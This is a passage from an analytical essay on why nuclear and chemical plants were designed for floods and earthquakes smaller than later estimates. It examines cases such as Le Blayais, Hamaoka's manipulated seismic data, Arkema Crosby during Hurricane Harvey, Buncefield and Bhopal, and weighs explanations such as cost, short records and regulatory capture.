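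Unit 1 kept its other two service water pumps, and a separate system, which needed only one of its three pumps, kept supplying water to its steam generators. IPSN calculated that if that system had failed as well, the operators would have had more than ten hours before the core melted. This margin was substantial, but the staff had unnecessarily reduced it. A high-water alarm sounded in Unit 4's control room at 10 p.m., but apparently nobody passed it on. If someone had, the operators would have shut Unit 1 down sooner, leaving less heat to remove.

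EDF and the French authorities then re-examined all the country's nuclear sites. Vial and Rebour list 13 sources of flooding in the new review. The old rule had covered five of them: river floods, dam failures, tides, storm surges and tsunamis. The additions include wind waves, heavy rain on the site and rising groundwater. As a result, EDF added flood protection at every French nuclear plant. *Complementary safety assessments*, by the French regulator ASNR, describes recalculating the flood level at periodic reviews and after exceptional events such as this one.

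### Oconee and Fort Calhoun

Oconee, in South Carolina, has three reactors downstream of the Jocassee dam. If the normal systems fail, a separate building called the standby shutdown facility can keep all three reactors cool, and a five-foot wall protects it from floods. In 1992 the plant's owner, Duke, estimated for the federal dam regulator that a dam failure would put 12.5 to 16.8 feet of water around this building. Duke left the wall as it was and maintained that its licence did not require the plant to withstand a dam failure.

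The NRC formally asked Duke about the hazard in August 2008. Duke replied that if the dam broke, the cores of all three reactors would be damaged about eight to nine hours later. The plant usually gets its emergency power from a hydroelectric station at the next dam downstream, rather than from diesel generators, and the flood threatened that station too. In June 2010, 18 years after the estimate, the NRC secured Duke's commitment to interim measures. Duke later strengthened the site and calculated a lower flood by changing its assumptions about how the dam would fail.

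Duke's best defence was that the 1992 study gave a flood height but no probability. A sound dam is unlikely to fail, and Jocassee has not failed. But because the wall was so low, the building's protection depended almost entirely on the dam. If the chance of a dam failure was one in 10,000 a year, that alone would have equalled the entire frequency that European regulators allow for events beyond the design basis. Duke therefore needed a well-supported failure frequency, and NRC staff thought its figure was too low.

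The design flood at Fort Calhoun in Nebraska was nominally high enough. The operator had committed to protecting the plant against the Missouri River up to 1,014 feet above sea level, partly by stacking sandbags on top of steel floodgates, but NRC inspectors concluded that the sandbags would not hold at that height. In October 2010 the agency rated the violation yellow, the second most serious of its four grades, and the operator improved its barriers.

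The river flooded the site the following June, reaching nearly 1,007 feet, about three feet above the surrounding ground. The plant's important buildings stayed dry, and the reactor was already shut down for refuelling. Enforcement came before the flood, but the water stayed some seven feet below the design level, so the flood did not show whether the old sandbag plan would have failed. The case shows the value of checking the protection itself, because a review that only compared the design flood with published estimates would have found nothing wrong.

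### Kashiwazaki-Kariwa and North Anna

Two plants have experienced more than twice the shaking they were designed for. On 16 July 2007 an earthquake of magnitude 6.6 struck near TEPCO's seven-reactor Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant on Japan's west coast. The four reactors that were running or starting up shut down automatically. A transformer caught fire and a little radioactive water leaked into the sea, but inspectors found no significant damage to the main safety equipment. Kamisawa (2026), in *Origin and Motivation of Data Fabrication of Design Basis Seismic Ground Motion*, attributes the strong shaking partly to an underground structure that amplified the waves.

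TEPCO had concluded in 2003 that a nearby offshore fault, which it had discounted when it applied for its licences, could be active. It told the regulator but did not tell the public until after the earthquake. This is therefore partly a case of an operator already recognising a greater hazard, although TEPCO had not calculated 680 gals.

North Anna, in Virginia, was about 18 kilometres from the epicentre of a magnitude 5.8 earthquake on 23 August 2011. Both reactors shut down and lost grid power, and all four emergency diesel generators started. One failed within an hour because of a badly fitted gasket, and staff connected a spare. Storage casks weighing over 100 tonnes slid by up to 11 centimetres. The NRC found no significant damage to safety equipment and allowed the plant to restart in November. A year before the earthquake, the agency had published an assessment showing that earthquake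 hazard estimates had risen for many plants in the central and eastern United States.

By contrast, IPSN found that the water at Le Blayais had passed over obstacles 5 to 5.3 metres high. That is at most 28 centimetres above the design level, but it disabled whole groups of pumps, so the cliff edge was much sharper than in either earthquake.

Two earthquakes are weak grounds for assuming that every plant can withstand twice its design motion. The strongest shaking at North Anna lasted only a few seconds, and peak acceleration is a crude measure of damage, because equipment also responds to the duration and frequency of the motion. An operator that relies on such a margin has to calculate it for its own plant, and cannot use the same margin both to cover uncertainty about the equipment and to excuse a low hazard estimate.

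### Hamaoka

Chubu Electric Power, which operates the Hamaoka plant, manipulated the hazard estimate itself. The plant is on the Pacific coast about 200 kilometres west of Tokyo, in an area where seismologists expect a great earthquake along the Nankai Trough. The company applied to restart Unit 4 in 2014 and Unit 3 in 2015. The plant's reactors have been shut since 2011, so none has run on the basis of the manipulated figures.

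To estimate the shaking from a particular fault, engineers can simulate the earthquake many times with random variations, and each run gives a different seismic wave. Chubu told Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority in 2019 that it generated 20 waves, calculated their average and used the wave closest to that average as the representative one. According to Kamisawa, writing for a civic group critical of nuclear power, Chubu's staff had instead, from 2012 or earlier, generated one set of 20 after another until a set produced a wave close to what they wanted. Kamisawa writes that they later sometimes chose the wave first, then picked the other 19 to make it look average.

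If the waves vary around the true average with a standard deviation of 20 percent, the average of 20 random waves has a standard deviation of 20/√20, or about 4.5 percent. Staff who generated 100 sets and kept the lowest could expect an average about 11 percent too low. Choosing the wave first allows a much larger error. About one wave in 15 is at least 30 percent below the true average, and staff who started with such a wave would only need to find 19 others scattered around it. In either case, the regulator would see 20 plausible waves with the chosen one near the middle.

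Kamisawa dates the change of method to May 2018, when the regulator asked Chubu to assume that an earthquake on a fault beside the plant could rupture to within five kilometres of the surface instead of eight, which would increase the calculated shaking. Chubu's published maximum for this fault was 1,115 gals, just under the proposed value of 1,200. Kamisawa guesses that staff wanted to avoid exceeding the proposed value by much. The head of Chubu's nuclear department also thought there had probably been an intention to make the shaking look smaller, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Nobody has established what an honest selection would have given, so it is unknown whether the shaking would have exceeded the proposed value, or by how much.

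People inside the company tried to stop the practice. A Kyodo report in Japan Today describes several whistleblower reports since 2018 on which Chubu took no action. According to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026), senior managers dismissed concerns raised in 2019 and 2021. In 2023 the regulator considered the company's ground motion estimate "generally appropriate". It learned of the manipulation only in February 2025, from an outside source, and suspended its review after Chubu made the matter public in January 2026. Nippon.com's *La carte et la situation des centrales nucléaires japonaises en 2026* (2026) adds that, according to the regulator, Chubu tried to conceal evidence after the inquiry began.

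In March 2026 Chubu reported at least 105 cases of repeated generation and three confirmed cases in which staff had chosen the wave first. In September a committee of outside lawyers found improper practices, including false explanations and concealment, in at least 208 of 225 suspect assessments, according to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026). The records for the other 17 were too incomplete to judge. The 225 were already under suspicion, so the proportion does not apply to all of Chubu's work.

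ABC News' *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data* (2026) reports that the committee also found that top managers had made an early restart a key target and harshly reprimanded the team responsible for the application. The committee did not link the president or the chairman directly to the manipulation. In a column for the Sankei newspaper, the journalist Takaaki Ishii notes the committee's observation that Chubu regarded the ground motion the regulator demanded as unrealistic. Regulators can ask for too much, and Chubu could have made that argument openly, with the full range of simulations, and let the regulator weigh it.

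On 14 September 2026 Chubu announced that it would withdraw both restart applications and that its president and chairman would resign. It intends to reapply after reforms. According to Jiji Press' *Court Finds Hamaoka Reactor Restart Unlikely after Scandal*, a court rejected a lawsuit in October to stop the reactors from operating, because the regulator was now unlikely to approve a restart. The court did not decide whether the plant was safe. The Straits Times' *Japan nuclear plant operator Chubu Electric ordered to improve operations* reports that the industry ministry issued an improvement order on 6 November. Chubu submitted its plan on 26 November and announced penalties for 13 people, according to CNA's *Chubu Electric penalises 13 people over Hamaoka seismic data misconduct*.

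The nuclear regulator had not yet imposed its own penalty at the start of December. Xinhua reported on 1 December, citing Japanese media and their unnamed sources, that the regulator's secretariat had placed the violation in the most serious of four categories and that a penalty was likely before the end of the year.

Kamisawa argues that the regulator should at least have checked the supporting data and how Chubu produced them. The regulator could not have detected the selection from the 20 submitted waves alone. It could have required every simulation, including the discarded ones, or supplied the starting values for the random variations itself and repeated the calculation. Either check would have made the manipulation much harder without relying on a whistleblower.

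### How common the gap is

An accident, an inspection or a complaint revealed each of these cases, so they cannot show how many plants have a similar gap. The best evidence on that comes from the United States, where in March 2012 the NRC asked every operator to recalculate the flood and earthquake hazards at its plants with current data and methods and compare the results with each plant's design basis.

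Bloomberg journalists reviewed the flood submissions in 2019 and found that 54 of about 60 plants faced at least one flood hazard greater than the one in their design. Heavy rain exceeded the design at 53 plants, river flooding at 25 and storm surge at 19.

Most older American plants therefore have a design basis below current flood estimates, but this does not mean that nine in ten were in as much danger as Le Blayais. Heavy rain may leave only a few centimetres of water against a door, which staff can keep out with a simple barrier. The new calculations also often used a deliberately extreme storm with no stated frequency, so the count cannot be used to judge how likely any of these floods are. The 25 plants whose river flood estimates exceeded their design basis are more worrying, because a river can surround a site for weeks and block its access roads.

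The earthquake results varied more. New estimates exceeded the design motion at many plants in the central and eastern states, in some cases only for rapid vibrations that do little harm to large structures. The NRC required about 20 sites to do a full seismic risk analysis and accepted more limited checks from others.

In March 2012, before it had these results, the NRC also ordered operators to obtain portable pumps, generators and other equipment that could cool the fuel after a plant lost its installed systems. The industry set up two national depots with further supplies. Portable equipment can help no matter what caused the loss, including a hazard that nobody predicted, as long as the equipment itself survives the hazard.

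NRC staff had drafted a rule requiring operators to protect the portable equipment against the recalculated hazards. In January 2019, the commissioners voted three to two to remove that requirement and keep protection against the original design basis as the general standard. The majority held that the agency could require more protection at individual plants where its rules on upgrades justified it. The dissenters objected that operators would need to prepare only for hazards calculated decades earlier.

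The practical difference may have been smaller than the dispute implied, because most operators had already checked their portable equipment against the new figures. Still, operators can abandon a voluntary arrangement more easily than a legal requirement. The dissenters seem to have had the better argument, since equipment meant for events beyond the design basis should at least withstand the larger events that the operator has calculated.

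The recalculated figures will also go out of date. In April 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the NRC relied mainly on historical data and did not fully consider how climate change might alter hazards at nuclear plants. It recommended that the agency assess whether its licensing and oversight adequately address these risks, plan how to fill any gaps, and write guidance on using climate projections. The NRC replied that its existing safety margins and layers of protection provide reasonable assurance. Its staff now follow new research on natural hazards, but no rule requires operators to repeat the calculations by a set date.

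## Floods and explosions in the chemical and process industries

A chemical plant often has no single design flood to compare with a published estimate. Its operator's assumptions about the worst event are spread across hazard reviews, emergency plans and the heights at which engineers mounted the equipment. But hazard reviewers usually count safeguards explicitly, so it is easy to see where they assumed that the safeguards would fail independently.

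### Layers of protection

Process engineers look for hazards in structured team reviews. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), the team examines the plant section by section and applies guide words such as "no", "more" or "reverse" to each flow, temperature and pressure. In a what-if analysis, the team asks what would happen if a particular thing failed. The team rates how often each scenario could start and how serious the result would be, then looks up the combination in a matrix that classes the risk as tolerable, intolerable or in between.

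For the worst combinations, a layer of protection analysis counts the safeguards already in place. Each one earns credits, and a credit conventionally stands for a tenfold reduction in risk. The US Chemical Safety Board's *Organic Peroxide Decomposition, Release, and Fire at Arkema Crosby Following Hurricane Harvey* (2018) lists three conditions for a credit, set by the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry body:

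1. The safeguard prevents the consequence when it works as designed.
2. It is independent of the event that started the scenario, and of every other safeguard credited in that scenario.
3. Somebody can check its claimed reliability, for example through tests or records.

Under the second condition, a safeguard can deserve credit in one scenario but not in another. If lightning cuts the grid supply, a diesel generator and a tank of liquid nitrogen are both still available, but a flood could disable both at once. The team therefore has to judge the credits separately for each starting event, and it cannot do so for an event it never listed.

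### The hazard analysis at Arkema Crosby

The Arkema plant at Crosby, near Houston, made organic peroxides, which manufacturers use to start the reactions that produce plastics. These compounds decompose slowly all the time and give off heat. Above a certain temperature they produce heat faster than they lose it, so the reaction accelerates and they can catch fire. For the 11 products in the plant's seven cold warehouses, this temperature ranged from 23 to 113 °F (−5 to 45 °C), so some needed refrigeration even in winter.

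In November 2013 a manager, two engineers and two operators carried out a what-if analysis of the warehouses. They expected power to fail several times in ten years, and noted that an outage of more than four hours could lead to a fire. The team judged the risk intolerable without safeguards. It gave two credits to the diesel generators and one to the liquid nitrogen, which workers could pipe into a warehouse to cool it without electricity. It gave a fourth for being able to move the peroxides to another cold warehouse or into refrigerated truck trailers. The four credits made the risk tolerable, and the team recommended nothing further.

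These credits were plausible for an ordinary power cut in dry weather, but the team documented no flood scenario. Arkema's corporate policy listed flooding as a possible starting event but did not require every team to consider it until 2014. On the usual five-year cycle, the next analysis of the Crosby warehouses would have been due in late 2018.

Leaving out the flood scenario could greatly understate the risk of fire, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose power fails once every three years. Four credits reduce the risk by a factor of 10,000, so a power failure should lead to a fire about once in 30,000 years. If a flood deep enough to defeat every safeguard comes once in 5,000 years, floods cause fires six times as often as that. More generators on the same ground would hardly change this, just as extra trains do not reduce the common-cause term in the beta-factor model.

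### How one flood defeated the safeguards

Hurricane Harvey stalled over south-east Texas in late August 2017. Arkema stopped production, filled the fuel and nitrogen tanks, and left a crew of 12 at the plant. Staff expected that 40 inches of rain would put one or two feet of water on the site without affecting the safety systems. The plant's gauge recorded just over 39 inches, but the water rose to more than five feet in places. Water from the surrounding area kept the level rising on Monday 28 August even during long periods without rain.

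The grid supply failed first. On Sunday the crew cut power to the warehouses one at a time, before the water reached their electrical equipment, and used forklifts to load the peroxides into trailers, which they moved to higher ground. By night only one warehouse still had power. At about two in the morning the water reached the main transformers, and the whole site lost its grid supply.

Two generators started automatically. The flood stopped one, and the crew shut down the other at about five o'clock, before the water reached its electrical parts.

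The nitrogen system needed no electricity, but workers had to connect hoses to pipes outside the warehouses. On Sunday a supervisor with almost 40 years at the plant extended these pipes by a foot, which he believed would put the connections well above any flood. The connections were under water by Monday morning.

Only the trailers remained, each with diesel-powered refrigeration and enough fuel for more than a week. Six were already on higher ground, but the water had disabled the forklifts and the tractors that pulled the trailers, so three more had to stay beside the warehouses. The crew carried about 2,160 containers into the last of them by hand, finishing by flashlight around midnight. Water then got into the fuel tanks of all three.

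| Safeguard | Height of equipment | Effect of the flood |
|---|---|---|
| Diesel generators | One had its base about 2 feet above the ground | One failed, and the crew shut down the others |
| Liquid nitrogen | Pipe connections, raised by 1 foot during the flood | The connections were submerged |
| Three trailers beside the warehouses | Fuel tanks 3 feet 5 inches above the ground | Water about 5 feet deep stopped the cooling |
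| Six trailers on higher ground | Fuel tanks at an elevation of about 55.4 feet | The water reached about 54.5 feet, and the cooling probably continued |

The first trailer caught fire on the night of 30–31 August, and two more ignited at about 5 p.m. on 1 September. Emergency workers set fire to the other six on 3 September because nobody could safely check their contents. In all, more than 350,000 pounds (about 160 tonnes) of peroxides burned. Over 200 residents had to stay away from home for a week, and 21 people sought medical attention after exposure to the fumes. The flood had also weakened the emergency response. It had closed parts of Interstate 10, so officials kept another highway open through the evacuation zone, and police officers drove into the smoke.

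The trailers, the last safeguard, came close to working. The Chemical Safety Board judged that all of them would probably have stayed cold if they had been on the higher ground and staff could have remained to monitor them. Arkema used nine of the 11 trailers on site. Loading the trailers before the storm might therefore have prevented the fires, although the fuel tanks on the higher ground were only about 11 inches above the water. It would also have spared the crew from emptying the warehouses, extending the nitrogen pipes and watching the rest of the plant during the flood. The analysis had credited the nitrogen and the trailers as separate safeguards, but both depended on the same few people being able to move around the site.

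### Flood maps and staff memory

Arkema's plant dates from the 1960s, before anyone had mapped the area's flood risk. The federal flood map of 1985 showed minimal risk for nearly all of the site, and the 1996 map put most of it outside the 500-year floodplain. In 2007 a new map put the whole site within a floodplain, with the cold warehouses and the electrical supply in the 100-year zone. Arkema did not use the new map in its hazard reviews.

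In a September 2016 report, the company's insurer, FM Global, told the plant manager about the floodplains and identified a nearby ditch as a flood hazard. It estimated that a 500-year flood would cause five times as much property damage as a 100-year flood, but the report made no recommendation about flooding. The manager retired in early 2017, and his interim successor did not know of the report. Other employees appeared unaware of the risk it described.

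Staff relied on memory instead. Employees with up to 40 years at the plant could not recall more than two feet of water, and they named Tropical Storm Allison in 2001 as the worst flood. The rain gauge readings that the Chemical Safety Board collected do not match these recollections.

| Year | Storm | Most rain in two days near the plant (inches) |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Harvey | 26.5 |
| 1994 | Rosa | 23 |
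| 2015 | Unnamed | 13 |
| 2008 | Ike | 6.5 |
| 2005 | Rita | 3.8 |
| 2001 | Allison | 2.7 |

People may have remembered Allison because it devastated Houston, but it brought little rain to this part of the county. The 1994 storm brought almost as much rain as Harvey and raised Cedar Bayou, the nearest measured stream, to within about three feet of its 2017 level.

The published flood levels may also have been too low. The gauge on Cedar Bayou, installed in 1984, had recorded three 100-year floods before Harvey. If the 100-year level was right and the years were independent, the chance of at least three such floods in 33 years was about one in 230. This suggests the level was too low but does not prove it, because the county has 154 gauges and a few will have unusual records by chance.

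### Was the flood unforeseeable?

After the investigation, Arkema said that the report accurately depicted the "unforeseeable nature of the situation", according to The Texas Tribune (2018). The company has a fair argument, because the water rose more than two feet above the 500-year level, which was itself less than a foot above the 100-year level. The Chemical Safety Board also concluded that the plant's safeguards could probably have coped with a 100-year flood, and that following the industry guidance of the time would probably not have prevented the fires. A common engineering standard called for equipment at 54 feet, about six inches below the level the water reached. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) built its own critical buildings three feet above the 100-year level. At Crosby, that would have meant 55 feet, which might have been enough.

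Arkema had overlooked evidence that the site could flood seriously, but neither the map nor the insurer had identified water this deep as a 100-year or 500-year event. The charge that Arkema ignored a published estimate of such a flood is therefore weak.

Arkema's failure to consider what a flood would do to the safeguards is harder to excuse. As at Fukushima Daiichi, an engineer could have examined the effects of a flood without knowing how likely it was, and would have found that the generators, nitrogen connections and trailers all stood within a few feet of the ground. Arkema's own rules already prohibited taking credit for a safeguard that the starting event could disable.

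### Buncefield

The analysts at Crosby left out a known kind of event. Planners for the Buncefield fuel depot north of London had considered the kind of spill that occurred, but they wrongly assumed that the worst credible accident was a pool fire, in which spilled fuel burns where it lies.

Early on Sunday 11 December 2005, a tank at the depot overflowed while a pipeline was filling it with petrol. The level gauge had stuck, so the ordinary high-level alarms, which relied on its reading, did not sound. A separate switch that should have stopped the flow was not working. More than 250,000 litres escaped, and a cloud of vapour and mist spread beyond the site. When somebody raised the alarm, the firewater pump started automatically, and a spark from it probably ignited the cloud. The explosion injured 43 people and started a fire that burned for several days. Nobody died, largely because the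 surrounding offices were almost empty.

Overpressure is the rise in air pressure as a blast passes. A method in use at the time of the Buncefield explosion predicted 20 to 50 millibars for a vapour-cloud explosion in such open surroundings, enough to break windows. Official investigators estimated from the damage that overpressure reached 700 to 1,000 millibars in nearby car parks, at least 14 times the prediction. Later work put the overpressure inside much of the cloud above 2,000 millibars. A flame crossing open ground usually moves too slowly to produce a strong blast. At Buncefield, rows of trees and undergrowth probably made the burning gas turbulent and accelerated the flame, perhaps until part of the cloud detonated.

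Vapour clouds had exploded at fuel depots in Newark, New Jersey, in 1983, Naples in 1985 and Saint-Herblain, France, in 1991, so planners had good reason to include an explosion among the possible accidents. The standard methods predicted a far weaker explosion than this one, which gave planners much less reason to expect such violence. But the earlier explosions should at least have led someone to test whether those methods held for a large cloud surrounded by trees.

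The overflow also shows why alarms need separate sensors. Three alarms that read the same gauge all fail if the gauge sticks, so they count as one safeguard. The independent switch was a second safeguard on paper, but it deserved credit only if someone kept it working.

### Bhopal

Several safeguards were not in working order during the chemical industry's worst accident. On the night of 2–3 December 1984, water entered a tank of methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic liquid, at Union Carbide's pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. The reaction heated the tank, and about 40 tonnes of gas escaped over the city. The gas killed several thousand people, and estimates of the eventual death toll are much higher. Union Carbide attributed the water to sabotage, while Indian investigators attributed it to the washing of connected pipes.

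| Safeguard | Condition that night |
|---|---|
| Refrigeration to keep the tank cool | Shut down months earlier |
| Scrubber to neutralise escaping gas | On standby, and designed for a much smaller flow |
| Flare to burn escaping gas | Disconnected for maintenance |
| Water jets to absorb gas in the air | Unable to reach the top of the vent |

Decisions by the plant's management had left some of these safeguards out of service, and others would have been too small for this reaction even in perfect condition. No single physical event disabled them all, as the flood did at Crosby. In a layer of protection analysis, an analyst who checked each safeguard's capacity and maintenance records should have given most of them no credit, while one who only counted the equipment on a plant diagram would have found four layers.

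### Rules on natural hazards and loss of power

After Crosby, the Chemical Safety Board asked the Center for Chemical Process Safety to write fuller guidance on extreme weather. According to the board's *Recommendations Status Change Summary*, the center revised a monograph that covers floods, earthquakes, wildfires and about a dozen other hazards. The monograph advises companies to treat data on natural hazards as part of their process safety information, get help from outside experts or their insurer, and identify which equipment each hazard could damage. In June 2020, the board accepted the revision and closed its recommendation.

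The guidance is voluntary, and it repeats federal recommendations on how high to place emergency power. The board had found in 2018 that those heights would have been too low at Crosby. A company would gain more from following the monograph's advice to look for vulnerable equipment than from adopting a standard height.

The European Union's Seveso III directive of 2012 requires operators with large quantities of dangerous substances to cover natural causes of accidents, such as floods and earthquakes, in their safety reports and to review the reports at least every five years. In Britain, the Environment Agency recommends a hazard and operability study (HAZOP) for flooding. It tells operators to place electrical supplies above the predicted flood level, make them flood-resistant or be able to isolate them safely, and to plan for all flood defences failing. The directive does not set a flood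 height or frequency, so the quality of the flood assessment still depends on the operator's estimate and the regulator's scrutiny.

The US EPA's Risk Management Program covers plants with large amounts of listed substances. The agency's 1996 rules for the program did not explicitly require plants to consider floods, because it thought a properly conducted hazard analysis would normally do so. On 27 February 2024 the EPA administrator signed a rule that expressly required hazard reviews to address natural hazards and loss of power, and required backup power for equipment that monitors releases.

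After a change of government, the agency announced in March 2025 that it was reconsidering the rule, according to EPA's *Risk Management Program Safer Communities by Chemical Accident Prevention Final Rule*. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements*, published in February 2026, proposes changing the provisions on natural hazards and power loss, among others. The agency wants to remove duplication and burdens where no specific data show that the requirements reduce accidents. In August 2026, the law firm Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* reported that the comment period had closed and that a final rule was expected later in the year. Until the agency issues one, the 2024 requirements remain in effect.

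Accident counts are a poor test of a rule about rare floods, since even a very effective rule might take decades to visibly reduce them. Crosby also counts against the claim of duplication, because a team there completed a hazard analysis without documenting the flood risk that the agency had expected such an analysis to cover.

The same disagreement affects a separate programme on chemical spills into water. In October 2026 the EPA delayed its deadline for response plans from 2027 to 2030 and removed references to climate change, which could narrow the range of scenarios that plants must consider, according to The National Law Review's *EPA Delays Clean Water Act Hazardous Substance Facility Response Plan Requirements* (2026).

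Even the 2024 rule would probably not have applied to Arkema's cold warehouses. The company counted only two chemicals at Crosby, sulphur dioxide and isobutylene, as covered by the Risk Management Program, and the 2024 rule did not add organic peroxides to the list. The Chemical Safety Board asked the EPA in 2002 to cover substances that can react dangerously on their own, and repeated the request after the fires. The EPA relies instead on a general legal duty to handle extremely hazardous substances safely, which does not explicitly require review teams to consider floods.

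## Explanations for design bases set too low

The remedy for a design basis set too low depends on why it was low. A rule requiring companies to study the hazard would have helped at Arkema, where analysts never considered a flood, but not at Chubu, where staff simulated an earthquake many times and discarded results they did not want. The five main explanations are honest disagreement among scientists, short records and weak official codes, the cost of upgrades, regulators who depend on operators, and deliberate distortion. Acton and Hibbs (2012) consulted Japanese officials and executives for *Why Fukushima Was Preventable*, a Carnegie Endowment study, and found no consensus on which factors had mattered most.

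### Honest scientific disagreement

Experts may disagree about a hazard, and designers may reasonably follow the view that later proves wrong. The best evidence for this explanation is that specialists have sometimes badly misjudged hazards. In January 2011 the government's earthquake headquarters, which had warned in 2002 of a tsunami off Fukushima, repeated its forecast of a 99 percent chance of a magnitude 7.5 earthquake in the neighbouring Miyagi region within 30 years. Two months later a magnitude 9 earthquake began there, releasing nearly 180 times as much energy.

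But doubt about an estimate justifies giving it less weight, not ignoring it. Disagreement among seismologists also cannot explain failures unrelated to seismology. Acton and Hibbs think the clearest warning signs were procedural. TEPCO apparently did not model how a tsunami would run up over the plant's actual layout, although the Japanese method called for site-specific data. The regulator neither commissioned nor reviewed any such study for the plant.

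If honest error were the main reason design bases are set too low, later research should lower hazard estimates about as often as it raises them, unless the methods were biased.

### Short records and official codes

Short records can bias a method even when everyone is honest. Engineers plan for what they have seen, and their experience then becomes a requirement in an official code. In the 1970s, German engineers designed reactors to withstand the crash of an F-104 fighter because the air force had lost 292 of its 916 F-104s in the previous decade. They did not explicitly design for the crash of a passenger jet, which became a concern after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

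Japan's official guidance said little about tsunamis, and no tsunami experts helped draft the tsunami passage in a 2006 guide. A 1990 guide required plants to cope with a "short-term" loss of power, which the industry took to mean 30 minutes or less. In February 2011 the regulator let Fukushima Daiichi's Unit 1 run for another ten years after a review that focused on ageing equipment. TEPCO could comply with all these rules without considering how high a tsunami might be.

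However, longer records and better guidance existed. One compilation lists 12 tsunamis higher than ten metres in and around Japan since 1498. In 1983, the IAEA called for computer modelling of tsunamis. Taiwan's Chinshan plant, built in the 1970s to essentially the same design as Fukushima's Units 2 and 3, had a design tsunami of 10.73 metres and stood at 12 metres. Engineers of that period could clearly arrive at a design tsunami far above three metres, although Chinshan's figure does not show what Fukushima needed, because the coasts differ.

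This explanation also leaves open why the code was weak. One way to test the explanation is to look at what happens after a code changes. If a weak code was the main problem, operators should close the gap fairly soon, as EDF did in the seven years after the flood at Le Blayais. If the gap persists, cost or weak enforcement is a more likely cause.

### Costs now, benefits later

An operator pays for an upgrade immediately, while the benefit is an accident that would probably not have happened anyway. Suppose a wall costs $100 million and would prevent a flood from causing a $100 billion accident at a plant with 20 years left to run. If such a flood has an annual chance of one in 10,000, the wall avoids an expected loss of

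20 × $100 billion / 10,000 = $200 million

so it is worth building. But if the operator would bear only a tenth of the damage, its own expected saving is $20 million, and it declines. At one in 1,000 a year, its share rises to $200 million, and it builds.

| Annual chance of the flood | Expected loss avoided | Operator's tenth | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $20 million | $2 million | The wall is not worth its cost to anyone |
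| 1 in 10,000 | $200 million | $20 million | Society would gain, but the operator declines |
| 1 in 1,000 | $2 billion | $200 million | The operator builds |

The wall is worth its cost to society if the annual chance exceeds one in 20,000, but to this operator, which bears a tenth of the liability, only if it exceeds one in 2,000. Suppose a geologist estimates one in 1,000 and the operator's consultant estimates one in 10,000. The operator would build the wall if it used the geologist's estimate, but not if it used the consultant's. If it bore full liability, either estimate would justify the wall, so it could build without settling the dispute.

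Delay also weakens the financial case. With only ten years left, the expected loss avoided at one in 10,000 is $100 million, which equals the cost. Discounting future losses at 8 percent a year similarly reduces the original $200 million to about $98 million.

Some safety experts and regulators told Acton and Hibbs that the cost-benefit tests in the American backfit rule discourage expensive upgrades. Japan had no such rule, but its regulators did not routinely require changes to equipment either.

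A stronger objection is that Japanese utilities, unlike nearly all other nuclear operators, face unlimited liability, so by this reasoning TEPCO should have counted the whole loss. But a company cannot lose more than it owns, so one worth $10 billion that causes a $100 billion accident still bears only a tenth of the loss. Liability also has no effect on a company that considers an accident impossible. Plant owners had apparently asked for unlimited liability themselves, to show local residents how confident they were. Acton and Hibbs suggest that this belief that a severe accident was impossible was perhaps the most important cause, in which case TEPCO may never have weighed the cost of one.

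Some protection is also cheap. EDF's programme after the Le Blayais flood cost €110 million for 19 nuclear stations, or less than €6 million each. In the example, an operator bearing a tenth of the damage would buy an effective measure at that price even if the chance of that damage was one in 10,000. Cost is therefore a better explanation for a missing seawall than for generators left in a basement. Shortfalls should be largest where protection is expensive, liability is limited or the plant is close to closing.

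### Regulators who depend on operators

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. A regulator may accept weak hazard estimates because it needs expertise, staff or political support from that industry.

The best-known evidence comes from the commission that Japan's parliament, the Diet, set up after the Fukushima accident. The National Diet of Japan's *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* lists its ten members, who included a seismologist and a former chief prosecutor. After 900 hours of hearings, the commission concluded that the relationship between TEPCO and the regulator amounted to regulatory capture, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *a manmade accident*. Common Dreams' *Fukushima Nuclear Disaster 'Clearly Man-Made', says Parliamentary Panel* (2012) quotes the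 finding that both had "deliberately postponed decisions". DW's *Japan's 'man-made' disaster* (2012) reports that the commission blamed collusion and a lack of governance, and traced the root causes to organisations and regulation.

Acton and Hibbs describe how this dependence worked. The regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Senior officials moved to executive jobs at utilities, a practice known as *amakudari* ("descent from heaven"). Industry experts, some of them on loan, worked for the regulator's technical support agency. Those on loan might hesitate to criticise their employer, and even those who had left the industry might overlook the same dangers as their former colleagues.

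A regulator may also fail to act because it lacks authority. Some Japanese officials said the agency had no power to impose tsunami standards, though some industry executives disagreed. Acton and Hibbs think the agency's authority may not have mattered, because neither the regulator nor TEPCO considered an extreme tsunami a serious threat.

Hamaoka suggests that making a regulator formally independent does not solve the problem. The regulator Japan created after the Fukushima accident still broadly approved Chubu's manipulated ground motion in 2023. In The Japan News' *Hamaoka Nuclear Plant Restart Likely Delayed by Improper Earthquake Data* (2026), the safety engineer Hiroshi Yamagata says that the highly specialised expertise such data require, combined with Chubu's lack of internal oversight, may have allowed misconduct to grow. A regulator also struggles to check the data if only the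 operator can do the calculation. Dependence on the operator's data therefore seems a broader problem than capture. Researchers could measure its effect by comparing how quickly regulators with and without their own modelling staff respond to higher estimates.

### Deliberate distortion

An operator may also conceal a high estimate or manipulate the calculation to avoid one. World Nuclear News reported that Chubu's staff felt under pressure from senior management to manipulate the Hamaoka data. Yet before 2006 Chubu had voluntarily strengthened the same plant after raising its earthquake design basis, so pressure to restart the reactors is a more likely explanation than permanent dishonesty at the company.

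TEPCO had also deceived its regulator. Its top executives resigned in 2002 after the company confirmed that staff had falsified reports and concealed changes to plants for more than a decade. In one case, staff falsified the results of a containment leak test at Fukushima Daiichi. This is evidence about the company's honesty, but its handling of the known tsunami calculations involved delay and selective disclosure rather than invented results.

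In several other cases, the operator did not hide the higher estimate. Duke sent its flood study to the federal dam regulator, and EDF put its higher water level in a safety report. A design basis can stay too low even after the operator discloses a higher figure, if nobody has to act on that figure. Downer, the sociologist who described epistemic accidents, advises caution in alleging deception, because complex technical claims are genuinely ambiguous.

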